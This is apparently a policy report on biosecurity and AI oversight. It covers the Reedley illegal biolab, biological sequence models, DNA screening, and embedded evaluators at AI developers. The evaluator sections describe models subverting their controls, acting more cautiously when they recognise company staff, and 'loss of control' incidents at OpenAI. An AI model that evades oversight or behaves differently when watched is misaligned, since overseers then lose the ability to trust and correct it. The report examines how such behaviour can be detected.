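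The fullest account is *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which was interested in the owner's links to China. The owner, Jiabei Zhu, was a Chinese citizen who was wanted in Canada and living under a false name. His company sold fraudulent medical test kits. It had moved to Reedley from a similar unlicensed laboratory in Fresno after a fire and a threat of eviction.

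At least six public bodies had some authority over the site, and none had known that it was there.

| Body | Relevant authority | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| City of Reedley | Building code, with warrants from a court | Found the laboratory; inspected it under warrant on 16 March 2023 |
| Fresno County | Local public health | Inspected on 21 April; helped to clear the site under court orders |
| California Department of Public Health | Laboratory licences and medical waste | Inspected on 1 and 2 May |
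| FBI | Crime and weapons of mass destruction | Closed its first inquiry after about two months, having concluded that there were no such weapons |
| CDC | Select agents and imports of infectious material | Visited from 2 to 4 May; read labels but tested nothing |
| FDA | Medical devices | Led the investigation that ended in Zhu's arrest in October 2023 |

Local officials told the committee that the CDC refused to speak with them and sometimes hung up on them, until their member of Congress, Jim Costa, intervened. When CDC staff came, they counted at least 20 potentially infectious agents from the labels, including HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Thousands of other vials had unclear labels, labels in code or none at all.

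The CDC reported "no evidence of select agents or toxins". An official explained in an email that the material staff could identify was mostly outside the agency's authority or not a serious threat to public health, so tests were not urgently needed. The CDC still declined to test when the city offered to pay. During the clean-up in July, local officials reported finding a freezer labelled "Ebola". Nobody had a photograph of the label, and contractors had destroyed the samples by the time the CDC replied to an email about it.

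The CDC "strongly disputes" the committee's criticism, according to Newsweek. In a longer version of its reply, which appears in the partisan blog Legal Insurrection's post *FBI and CDC Slammed for “Dropping the Ball” on Illegal California Biolab*, the agency denies ignoring local requests and says it had no authority to investigate the building or seize samples on its own.

That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why the CDC didn't run tests. The city already had access to the building under a warrant and was asking the CDC to take samples. The committee also found no law against testing an unlabelled vial, and noted that the CDC tested suspected anthrax in 2001. The committee has the better argument here, because if officials look for select agents only where a label names one, anyone can avoid the country's strictest biological rules by removing the label.

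The committee described the danger more carefully than many headlines did. Apart from the possible Ebola, it judged the labelled pathogens inconsistent with a weapons programme. But pathogens that are not select agents, such as salmonella, can still do harm. In 1984 members of the Rajneeshee religious movement made more than 700 people in Oregon ill by spreading salmonella, bought from an American laboratory, on salad bars.

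Zhu's company likewise bought pathogens from respected American suppliers. The committee points out that buyers of certain cold medicines in the United States must show photo identification, because criminals can turn the medicines into methamphetamine. No similar federal rule applies to buying a pathogen that isn't on the list.

#### What changed afterwards

The first new laws were local. The Fresno City Council passed its *Infectious Disease Lab Accountability and Transparency Ordinance* in October 2023. It requires infectious disease laboratories to get a permit, and wilful violators face up to a year in jail and a $1,000 fine, according to The Business Journal.

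Fresno County's broader ordinance requires permits and yearly inspections for privately funded laboratories that handle infectious agents. It exempts those already regulated under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, the federal rules for laboratories that test patients' samples. The ordinance applies automatically only outside the cities, and a city must sign an agreement to take part. KVPR (2026), a local public radio station, found that few had done so by February 2026. A laboratory can therefore avoid the inspections by moving a few miles to a city that has not signed. Zhu's company had already moved a similar distance once.

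Congress has not acted. Rep. Jim Costa introduced the *Preventing Illegal Laboratories and Protecting Public Health Act of 2025* (U.S. House, 2025), which went to committee in October 2025 and was still there the following February (The Ripon Advance, *Kiley seeks action on stalled bill to end illegal bio labs*). That month, Costa and five colleagues asked for an immediate hearing (Office of Rep. Jim Costa, *Central Valley Congressman Costa Calls on Congress to Advance Bipartisan Illegal Biolab*, 2026).

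A Senate version, the *Preventing Illegal Laboratories and Protecting Public Health Act of 2026* (2026), followed in March. It would require distributors of highly pathogenic agents to keep logbooks. Neither bill appears to have become law, and both will expire when this Congress ends unless enacted.

Even a modest measure like a logbook would have helped here. Zhu's suppliers would have had a record of what they sold him, which investigators could have compared with the unmarked vials. The logbook wouldn't have revealed pathogens he imported secretly or grew himself. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* adds that American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard way to identify it.

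#### A second discovery in Las Vegas

After Reedley, state and federal officials told the city manager, Nicole Zieba, that the case was "an anomaly" and that the rules for clinical laboratories needed no change, according to The Business Journal. In early 2026 investigators searched a Las Vegas house that belonged to Zhu and found refrigerators, laboratory equipment and vials of unknown liquid.

*Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity* (Howell, 2026) reports that local officials learned of the house after several visitors had fallen seriously ill. This time the authorities did test the material, sending more than 1,000 samples to a national forensic laboratory. But the FBI said in March that much of it had degraded too badly to identify with certainty.

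According to Howell, Zhu apparently kept the laboratory running from federal custody. There is little public evidence for this. A briefing by the Nevada Office of Emergency Management describes an "attempt to open" a laboratory and says that people moved items there from California. The house could have been used mostly to store what remained of the old business. TribLive reported that Zhu's lawyer said his client had no part in any laboratory there.

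Whichever account is right, dangerous-looking material from a notorious case apparently sat on a residential street for more than two years. The Fresno Bee's *A biolab was found in Vegas* (2026) reports that Zieba was "not surprised" by the connection, which anyone could have found by searching public records online. No agency was responsible for making that search.

Two discoveries linked to one man are not enough to estimate how many other hidden laboratories exist. There may be very few, but because both discoveries were made by chance, the small number of known cases is not evidence of that.

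### AI models trained on biological sequences

The government knows even less about private work done entirely on computers. Some AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences much as a chatbot's model learns from text. They can help scientists interpret mutations and design new proteins. Universities and nonprofits, as well as companies, often build them.

Evo 2, from the nonprofit Arc Institute and its partners, is a leading published example. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learned from about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six computing operations per parameter for every letter:

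6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations.

| Rule | Threshold in operations | Evo 2 compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2023, for models trained mainly on biological sequences (revoked) | 10^23 | About 22 times higher |
| EU presumption of systemic risk in a general-purpose model | 10^25 | About a fifth |
| Frontier model under California law | 10^26 | About a forty-fifth |

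President Biden's 2023 executive order set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 training operations for AI models, and a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for biological models. The biological threshold was lower because these models are much smaller than chatbots but work directly with biological data. Developers of biological models above the threshold would have had to tell the government about their training, security and safety test results. Trump revoked the order a month before Evo 2 came out.

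California's law might not apply to a much larger biological model either. It covers models trained on broad data and designed for general use, and a model that only reads and writes DNA may meet neither condition. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model raises the same doubt. If a chatbot uses a biological model to design a DNA sequence, California may require a safety framework and critical incident reports from the chatbot's developer but not from the biological model's developer.

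The July 2026 research policy also mostly doesn't regulate these models. It doesn't prohibit purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person of concern takes part. If a federally funded scientist then proposes to make one of these agents in a laboratory, the ordinary reviews apply. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the White House will convene a group to monitor the field. The policy gives that group no power to demand information from a developer.

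In practice, American makers of biological models decide for themselves what precautions to take. Although no rule required it, Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data so that it would be poor at designing such viruses. This safeguard is only partial, because they published the model's weights, and someone with enough skill could train it further on the missing genomes.

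#### The argument against restrictions

Many of the scientists who build these models oppose restricting them. In March 2024 a large group of protein designers, including David Baker, who later signed the June open letter, published a statement of shared principles. They wrote that the benefits of their current tools far outweigh the potential for harm, and promised to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders.

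The same biological AI model can help design a vaccine or a toxin, and it is hard to remove one ability without damaging the other. A university team developing such a model can't afford a compliance department like OpenAI's. A threshold based on training compute would also fit these models badly, since a small model trained on carefully chosen viral data could be riskier than a large one trained on plant data. Once a model's weights are online, restrictions in one country mainly affect researchers who comply with them.

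These arguments are strong against licensing or banning biological models, but weaker against asking developers to report what they have built and how they tested it, which is all the 2023 order did. They also rely on DNA screening to catch a dangerous design later, and some suppliers can still legally skip screening. A company using its own money could train a biological model, design a virus with it and buy the DNA from such a supplier without having to tell the government, as long as the virus wasn't on a controlled list.

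## The institutions that monitoring would need

Monitoring an industry involves knowing which companies exist, deciding what good practice is, testing products, examining how companies behave, receiving reports when something goes wrong, finding out why, and penalising those who break the rules. In American aviation, one agency does most of this and a separate board investigates crashes. In AI and DNA synthesis, many bodies each do a small part of the work, and nobody does the rest.

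| Function | Who does it for AI | Who does it for DNA synthesis | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of companies | New York and Illinois, from January 2027 | Nobody; the industry consortium knows only its own members | A federal register for either industry |
| Standard-setter | NIST, with voluntary guidance; the EU, through its Code of Practice | NIST, for federally funded purchases; the consortium, for its members | An accepted standard for an AI audit |
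| Tester | British and American government institutes, by agreement; the EU's AI Office, by right | NIST, once its test programme begins | An American body with a right to test frontier models |
| Auditors | Private evaluators, by invitation; compulsory in Illinois from 2028 | Nobody | Auditors for DNA suppliers |
| Receiver of incident reports | California; New York and Illinois from January 2027; the AI Office | The FBI, for suspicious orders | A federal office for AI incidents |
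| Investigator | Attorneys general and the FTC, when they suspect a breach of the law | The FBI, when it suspects a crime | A body that studies failures whether or not anyone broke the law |
| Enforcer | Attorneys general, the FTC and the European Commission | Funding agencies and the Justice Department, where federal money is involved | An enforcer for suppliers with only private customers |

DNA screening is the easier of the two to test because anyone can place a trial order. The suppliers have built private versions of several of these institutions. According to Diggans (2025), in *Protecting DNA Data Storage*, their consortium had 40 members from ten countries. The members met monthly, shared a pathogen database and a form for reporting suspicious orders, and had a working group on test sequences.

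Participating suppliers had no way to make others join. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2026) summarises Jacob Beal and Tessa Alexanian's proposal that the industry develop enforceable standards. It notes that two decades of advocacy haven't yet produced the institutional capacity to do this.

In AI, by contrast, several outside groups now examine developers closely, but they have no agreed standard and mostly rely on access that the developers choose to give them.

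### Evaluators inside AI companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. These "embedded" evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Until recently, outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such a test couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model can also cause trouble inside the company long before a customer uses it, and much of the risk depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures. Apollo, which tests whether models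 secretly work against their developers, has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator itself. The incidents of 2026 nevertheless support the case for embedded evaluators.

The companies then argued with the evaluators over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be free of such control. Within days, Anthropic had apparently softened its position with some evaluators. Anthropic told Reuters that the description didn't fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports.

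The agreements that followed differ a good deal.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly what the company's own risk teams have, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, and transcripts |
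| Company's control over the report | Can require narrowly defined redactions | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions; results on internal-only models stay unpublished |
| Can the evaluator say what it couldn't check or publish? | Yes, without revealing the content | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic gives outside evaluators three levels of access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators at the first level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those at the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge publicly. The third adds employee-level access, which only METR is known to have. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's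 August risk report, is at the first level. The outside evaluator that matters most for biosecurity therefore has some of the weakest rights, although Anthropic says it will consider expanding them.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

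In November, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described its agreement with OpenAI enthusiastically. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes is a minor outlet and the pilot is still early, so this is only preliminary evidence. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment, with deeper access, in early 2027.

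Evaluators also need to talk to staff. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Either way, employees who aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way.

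### What an AI auditor would check

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing AI developers is premature given the state of the science. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies don't usually make claims about risk that are precise enough to check. Even a good score on an alignment test may only mean that the model learned to do well on the test.

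Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. Its pilot at OpenAI covers four:

- training didn't reward the model for subverting its controls;
- demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour;
- models haven't attempted it during internal use;
- if a model planned to do it, its reasoning would be detectable.

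Evidence could show that claims like these are false, but it's much harder to show that they are true. An evaluator who finds no attempt at subversion may have missed one, or the model may have behaved well because it noticed the evaluator.

Some evidence supports the second possibility. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but changed who they believed they were talking to. The average effect was small, but the models tended to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, while newer ones no longer do. An evaluator identified as a company employee may therefore see slightly more cautious behaviour than a customer does.

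Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants to sample models' behavior when the models don't detect that they are being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples don't help anyone anticipate new problems. Both have a point, and an evaluator with enough staff could combine sampling with tests designed for dangers that haven't appeared yet.

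For now, an auditor can establish whether a company did what it promised but can't certify that a frontier model is safe. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. This should help readers compare evaluators' access, but AEF-1 covers the conditions of an assessment, not how much evidence is enough to call a model safe.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

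The Enron scandal showed why auditors need to be independent of the companies they audit. In 2000 the energy company paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, including consulting. Challenging Enron's accounts would have put both payments at risk. Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding enormous debts, and Andersen collapsed the following year after its staff had shredded Enron documents. Until then the accounting profession had largely regulated itself, with audit firms reviewing one another.

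Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made several changes:

- Independent directors, instead of managers, hire the auditor and oversee its work.
- Audit firms can't sell many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.
- The partner in charge of an audit has to hand it over after five years.
- A firm can lose a client for a year if a member of its audit team moves straight into a top finance job there.
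- A new regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects their work and can fine or ban them.

Companies still pay their own auditors, but a compulsory fee funds the regulator, so no company can stop funding it in retaliation for strict oversight. The regulator's inspectors have continued to find serious deficiencies in many audits. The reform therefore didn't make auditors reliable by itself, but it made someone outside the profession responsible for catching their mistakes.

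AI evaluation in 2026 resembles auditing before Congress reformed it after Enron. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, which is close to the rule Congress adopted for auditors.

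Goodfire's position is also awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He adds that Goodfire's work, which is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, looks a lot like a contract job. That is fine, but it shouldn't count as an audit.

Nonprofits avoid the most obvious conflict of interest, which is being paid by the company they monitor. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI provides it with computing power and a place to work. Transluce still needs OpenAI's approval for the people it sends and for any additional access.

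Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, says flatly that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to step aside. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that embedding evaluators among employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

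Even officials with public salaries and legal powers can become too deferential to the companies they oversee. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential to banks.

Gyges probably goes too far. METR published unflattering findings about OpenAI's agents in August, and an evaluator that discloses its ties lets readers discount its conclusions accordingly. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners, and Gyges is right that METR's authority lasts only as long as Anthropic allows it.

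The simplest remedy would be for a public body to collect the fees and assign the auditors. An auditor hoping for more work would then have to impress the public body instead of the developer. If the body charged each large developer 0.05% of its annual revenue, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would pay $10 million a year.

### Are there enough qualified people?

Britain's AI Security Institute has about 250 staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST. Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute. Current figures for CAISI's staff are hard to find. NIST has a budget of more than $1 billion and thousands of employees, but most of them work on other things, such as atomic clocks and fire safety. The agency also has to build the new system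 for DNA screening.

In April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that Chris Fall would soon take over as director of CAISI. A better-run CAISI would still depend on developers' cooperation, as the British institute does. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, governments may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control, and that this could undermine the EU's AI Act and the laws in California and New York.

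The pool of private evaluators is also small. Anthropic and OpenAI have together named six organisations as embedded evaluators: METR, Apollo, Transluce, Goodfire, SecureBio and Accenture. METR works with both companies. There are others, such as Redwood Research, but Illinois will need auditors for every large developer from 2028.

The teams have at least grown. The Hugging Face reviewers spent a combined 18 working days at OpenAI. Apollo's six people will have about 500 over four months, nearly 30 times as many.

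"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says of METR's work at Anthropic in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its capacity just keeping up with the company's documents. Chiodo would want an auditor with matching expertise for every role on the development team. By that standard, each developer might need dozens of auditors, and many qualified people already work for developers.

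Precautions against leaks make the shortage of experts worse. Reuters reports that companies have discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's team at Anthropic keeps its work from other METR researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on different projects. These precautions are reasonable, but they prevent an expert from covering two companies or asking a colleague for help.

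The industry could afford many more evaluators. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A levy on the industry would pay for auditors without giving developers a say in who is hired.

Testing DNA suppliers would cost far less. A tester who placed four orders a year with each of the world's roughly 200 sellers of gene-length DNA, at $500 an order including staff time (an invented figure), would spend $400,000 a year. Even ten times that amount would be well below the $10 million that Congress once set aside for the AI Safety Institute.

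### How to inspect without spreading secrets

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how secrecy can limit what an outside assessor publishes. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could share its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information removed could help other developers move faster. METR was able to publish a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

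Anthropic's reason for the redaction is a good one, because a public guide to faster AI research could make the whole industry harder to control. But such a guide would also help Anthropic's competitors, so the redaction can protect the company's profits as well as the public. Readers can't tell how much each motive mattered. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, but no outside expert can check.

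One answer is to let a regulator read what the public can't. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but is still part of OpenAI's structure. Bank examiners send their findings to a government agency, which keeps most of them confidential. In American auditing, if an inspector criticises an audit firm's quality controls, the criticism becomes public only if the firm fails to fix the problem within a year. An AI regulator could use the same rule for security flaws, since early publication would help hackers.

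Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have dealt with trade secrets for decades. They visit commercial chemical plants under "managed access", which lets a company cover sensitive equipment as long as it shows in another way that it is complying. Similarly, an AI evaluator could run its own tests inside a developer's secure environment and leave with the results, without learning how the model is built.

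With DNA there are two secrets to protect. A customer's design may be commercially valuable, and a detailed list of dangerous sequences could help an attacker. The Institute for Progress' *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* argues that modern cryptography can protect central screening for machines in customers' laboratories. One such system works roughly like this:

1. The machine splits the requested sequence into short overlapping stretches and scrambles each one mathematically.
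2. Several servers apply secret keys to the scrambled stretches, so that no single server could reverse the process.
3. A database of dangerous sequences, scrambled with the same keys, looks for matches.
4. The machine receives permission to print if there are none.

The database's operators never see harmless designs, and the list is hidden from customers. When an order matches the list, part of this secrecy has to end so that a specialist can look at the order and judge it. The system also has to limit requests, or an attacker could reconstruct parts of the list by trying one sequence after another.

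Test results also need protection, because attackers could use them to find lax suppliers. The tester should send the results to the supplier and the government, and publish only totals.

### Reach across borders

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, says its V4 model is only three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer. No American or European auditor works in its offices. Foreign governments can still test DeepSeek's published models, because anyone can download them. CAISI tested earlier ones in 2025. But downloading a model doesn't reveal which incidents happened during its training or what the company uses internally.

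A country can sometimes get its inspectors into another country by threatening to cut off access to its market. China long prevented American inspectors from examining the work of Chinese audit firms, even when those firms' clients sold shares in New York. In a 2020 law, Congress threatened to remove those clients from American stock exchanges. By the end of 2022, the American regulator said it had complete access. A similar threat could work on a large DNA supplier with many American customers, but it would have less effect on an AI developer that gives its models away.

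An international network of government AI institutes has existed since 2024 and has run joint tests. It has no inspectors, and China wasn't among its founding members. Some people would like an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors account for nuclear material. The closest equivalent for AI would be to count advanced chips in large data centres. This could show that a company was able to train a very large model, but inspectors would still need access to the company to learn whether it had tested the model properly.

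The main precedent in biology is discouraging. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans these weapons but has no inspectors. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection protocol, and in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, partly because it feared inspections would expose biotechnology companies' trade secrets. Better cryptography weakens that objection for monitoring DNA orders, but not for laboratory visits.

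A shared screening standard is more realistic than a treaty with inspectors. In NTI's *Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction*, written with the World Economic Forum, experts from government and industry proposed standardised screening practices for the whole world. The consortium's protocol is the closest to such a standard so far. The consortium's 40 members include many of the largest suppliers, but they are less than 6% of the more than 700 on the map that Zakaria and colleagues cite.

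### The DNA security roadmap

The roadmap that the Institute for Progress published in June 2026 sets four goals for 2030: more than 80% of providers screen orders, screening is 90% accurate, attackers are kept uncertain, and legitimate customers can still get genetic material cheaply and without much trouble. The fourth goal is a useful restraint, because a system that treated every scientist as a suspect could meet the other three.

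The goals depend on one another. Suppose that 80% of suppliers screen orders and 90% of those recognise a dangerous sequence. Then 72% of suppliers would stop the order, and an attacker who chose one at random would have a 28% chance of success. An attacker who needed three recognisable pieces from three randomly chosen suppliers would succeed about 2% of the time. But an attacker who knew which suppliers were careless would probably get all three. Keeping the identities of careless suppliers secret therefore matters as much as raising the two percentages.

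Nobody can currently tell whether the world has met the first two goals. Measuring coverage requires a register of suppliers, and measuring effectiveness requires placing test orders with suppliers that have not volunteered to be tested. NIST's programme will cover only suppliers that want federally funded customers. A register open only to officials and testers would make both measurements possible without helping attackers.

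Monrad and colleagues reported in November that Tessa Alexanian, who had spent several years building a free screening tool, had taken charge of their DNA security programme. They expect significant progress on policy and tools in 2027. They also want to pass signs of misuse to law enforcement, which makes sense because if a supplier refuses an order without reporting it, the buyer may just go to another supplier.

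### Federal audit bills and an investigation board

The bipartisan bills that Tam describes would give the federal government several of the missing functions for AI, but proposals in Congress differ on who would do the checking. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a test programme at the Department of Energy, which would have to hire or borrow the experts it needs. Developers of advanced models would have to take part before deploying them or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The VET AI Act, which Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito introduced in 2024, would instead have NIST write voluntary guidelines for private auditors. These would help create the missing standard, but the bill wouldn't require anyone to hire an auditor.

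An audit looks for problems on a schedule, so it can't replace an investigation after something has gone wrong. Proposals for an AI incident board usually take the National Transportation Safety Board as their model. When an aeroplane crashes, the board leads the investigation, and the airline and manufacturer supply technical help under its direction. It publishes the facts, a probable cause and recommendations. It can't fine anyone, and people suing for damages can use its factual findings as evidence but not its conclusion about the cause. These limits make companies less afraid to cooperate.

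In July, such a board could have set its own dates and questions instead of accepting OpenAI's. According to Tom's Guide, METR thinks an investigator should read transcripts, interview employees, and study the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour. All three require access that a company can refuse to an investigator who is there at its invitation.

The United States has tried something similar for cybersecurity. The Cyber Safety Review Board began work in 2022 and concluded two years later that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into government email accounts. The board was created by executive order and had no subpoena power. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed its members while they were investigating another Chinese hacking campaign. An AI board would need a basis in statute, subpoena power and members the government can't easily remove.

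The board would also have to choose its cases. California's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" at OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No board could investigate 80 incidents at one company as thoroughly as investigators examine an air crash. It could study the few that best reveal a new kind of failure and leave the rest to the company and its auditor.

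### One regulator, several bodies or licensed auditors?

A single regulator could combine most of these functions. It would see incident reports alongside audit results, and it could assign scarce experts where they were most useful. It could also notice connections between the two industries, such as someone designing a virus with a model's help and then ordering the DNA. Companies would have one set of forms to complete, and no official could refer them to another agency.

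The main danger of relying on a single federal regulator is that oversight would fail everywhere if that regulator failed. A president who disliked its work could appoint a friendly director or stop enforcing the rules. In 2026 state attorneys general were able to sue OpenAI while the FTC was still asking questions because they didn't need federal permission.

Several specialised bodies would each know their subject better than a single agency would. Someone who can judge a suspicious DNA order may know nothing about reinforcement learning. The United States already has many of these bodies, so Congress could give NIST, the FBI and others clearer duties and more money instead of spending years building a new agency.

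The best argument against dividing monitoring among several bodies is that the Reedley laboratory went unnoticed even though six public bodies had some authority over it. Dividing the work is safe only if one body is required to receive every report and make sure that another acts on it.

**Private auditors licensed by the government** could grow faster than a government agency and pay salaries closer to those of AI companies. They could also specialise, and each developer would pay for its own audit. California has taken a first step by setting rules for recognising auditors. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see a strong verification ecosystem as a way to give policymakers better evidence while the risks are still uncertain.

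Even if AI auditors were licensed, companies could still shop for a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, officially recognised credit rating agencies were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated, and they gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. Licensed AI auditors would face the same temptation unless a public body assigned them to companies and inspected their work. That body would need enough experts to recognise a bad audit.

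Licensed auditors supervised by a strong public regulator are probably the best choice for frontier AI, because useful audits take months and governments can't quickly hire enough people to carry them out. The government should do most of the checking of DNA suppliers itself, because an official can learn a great deal about a supplier in a few weeks by ordering test sequences.
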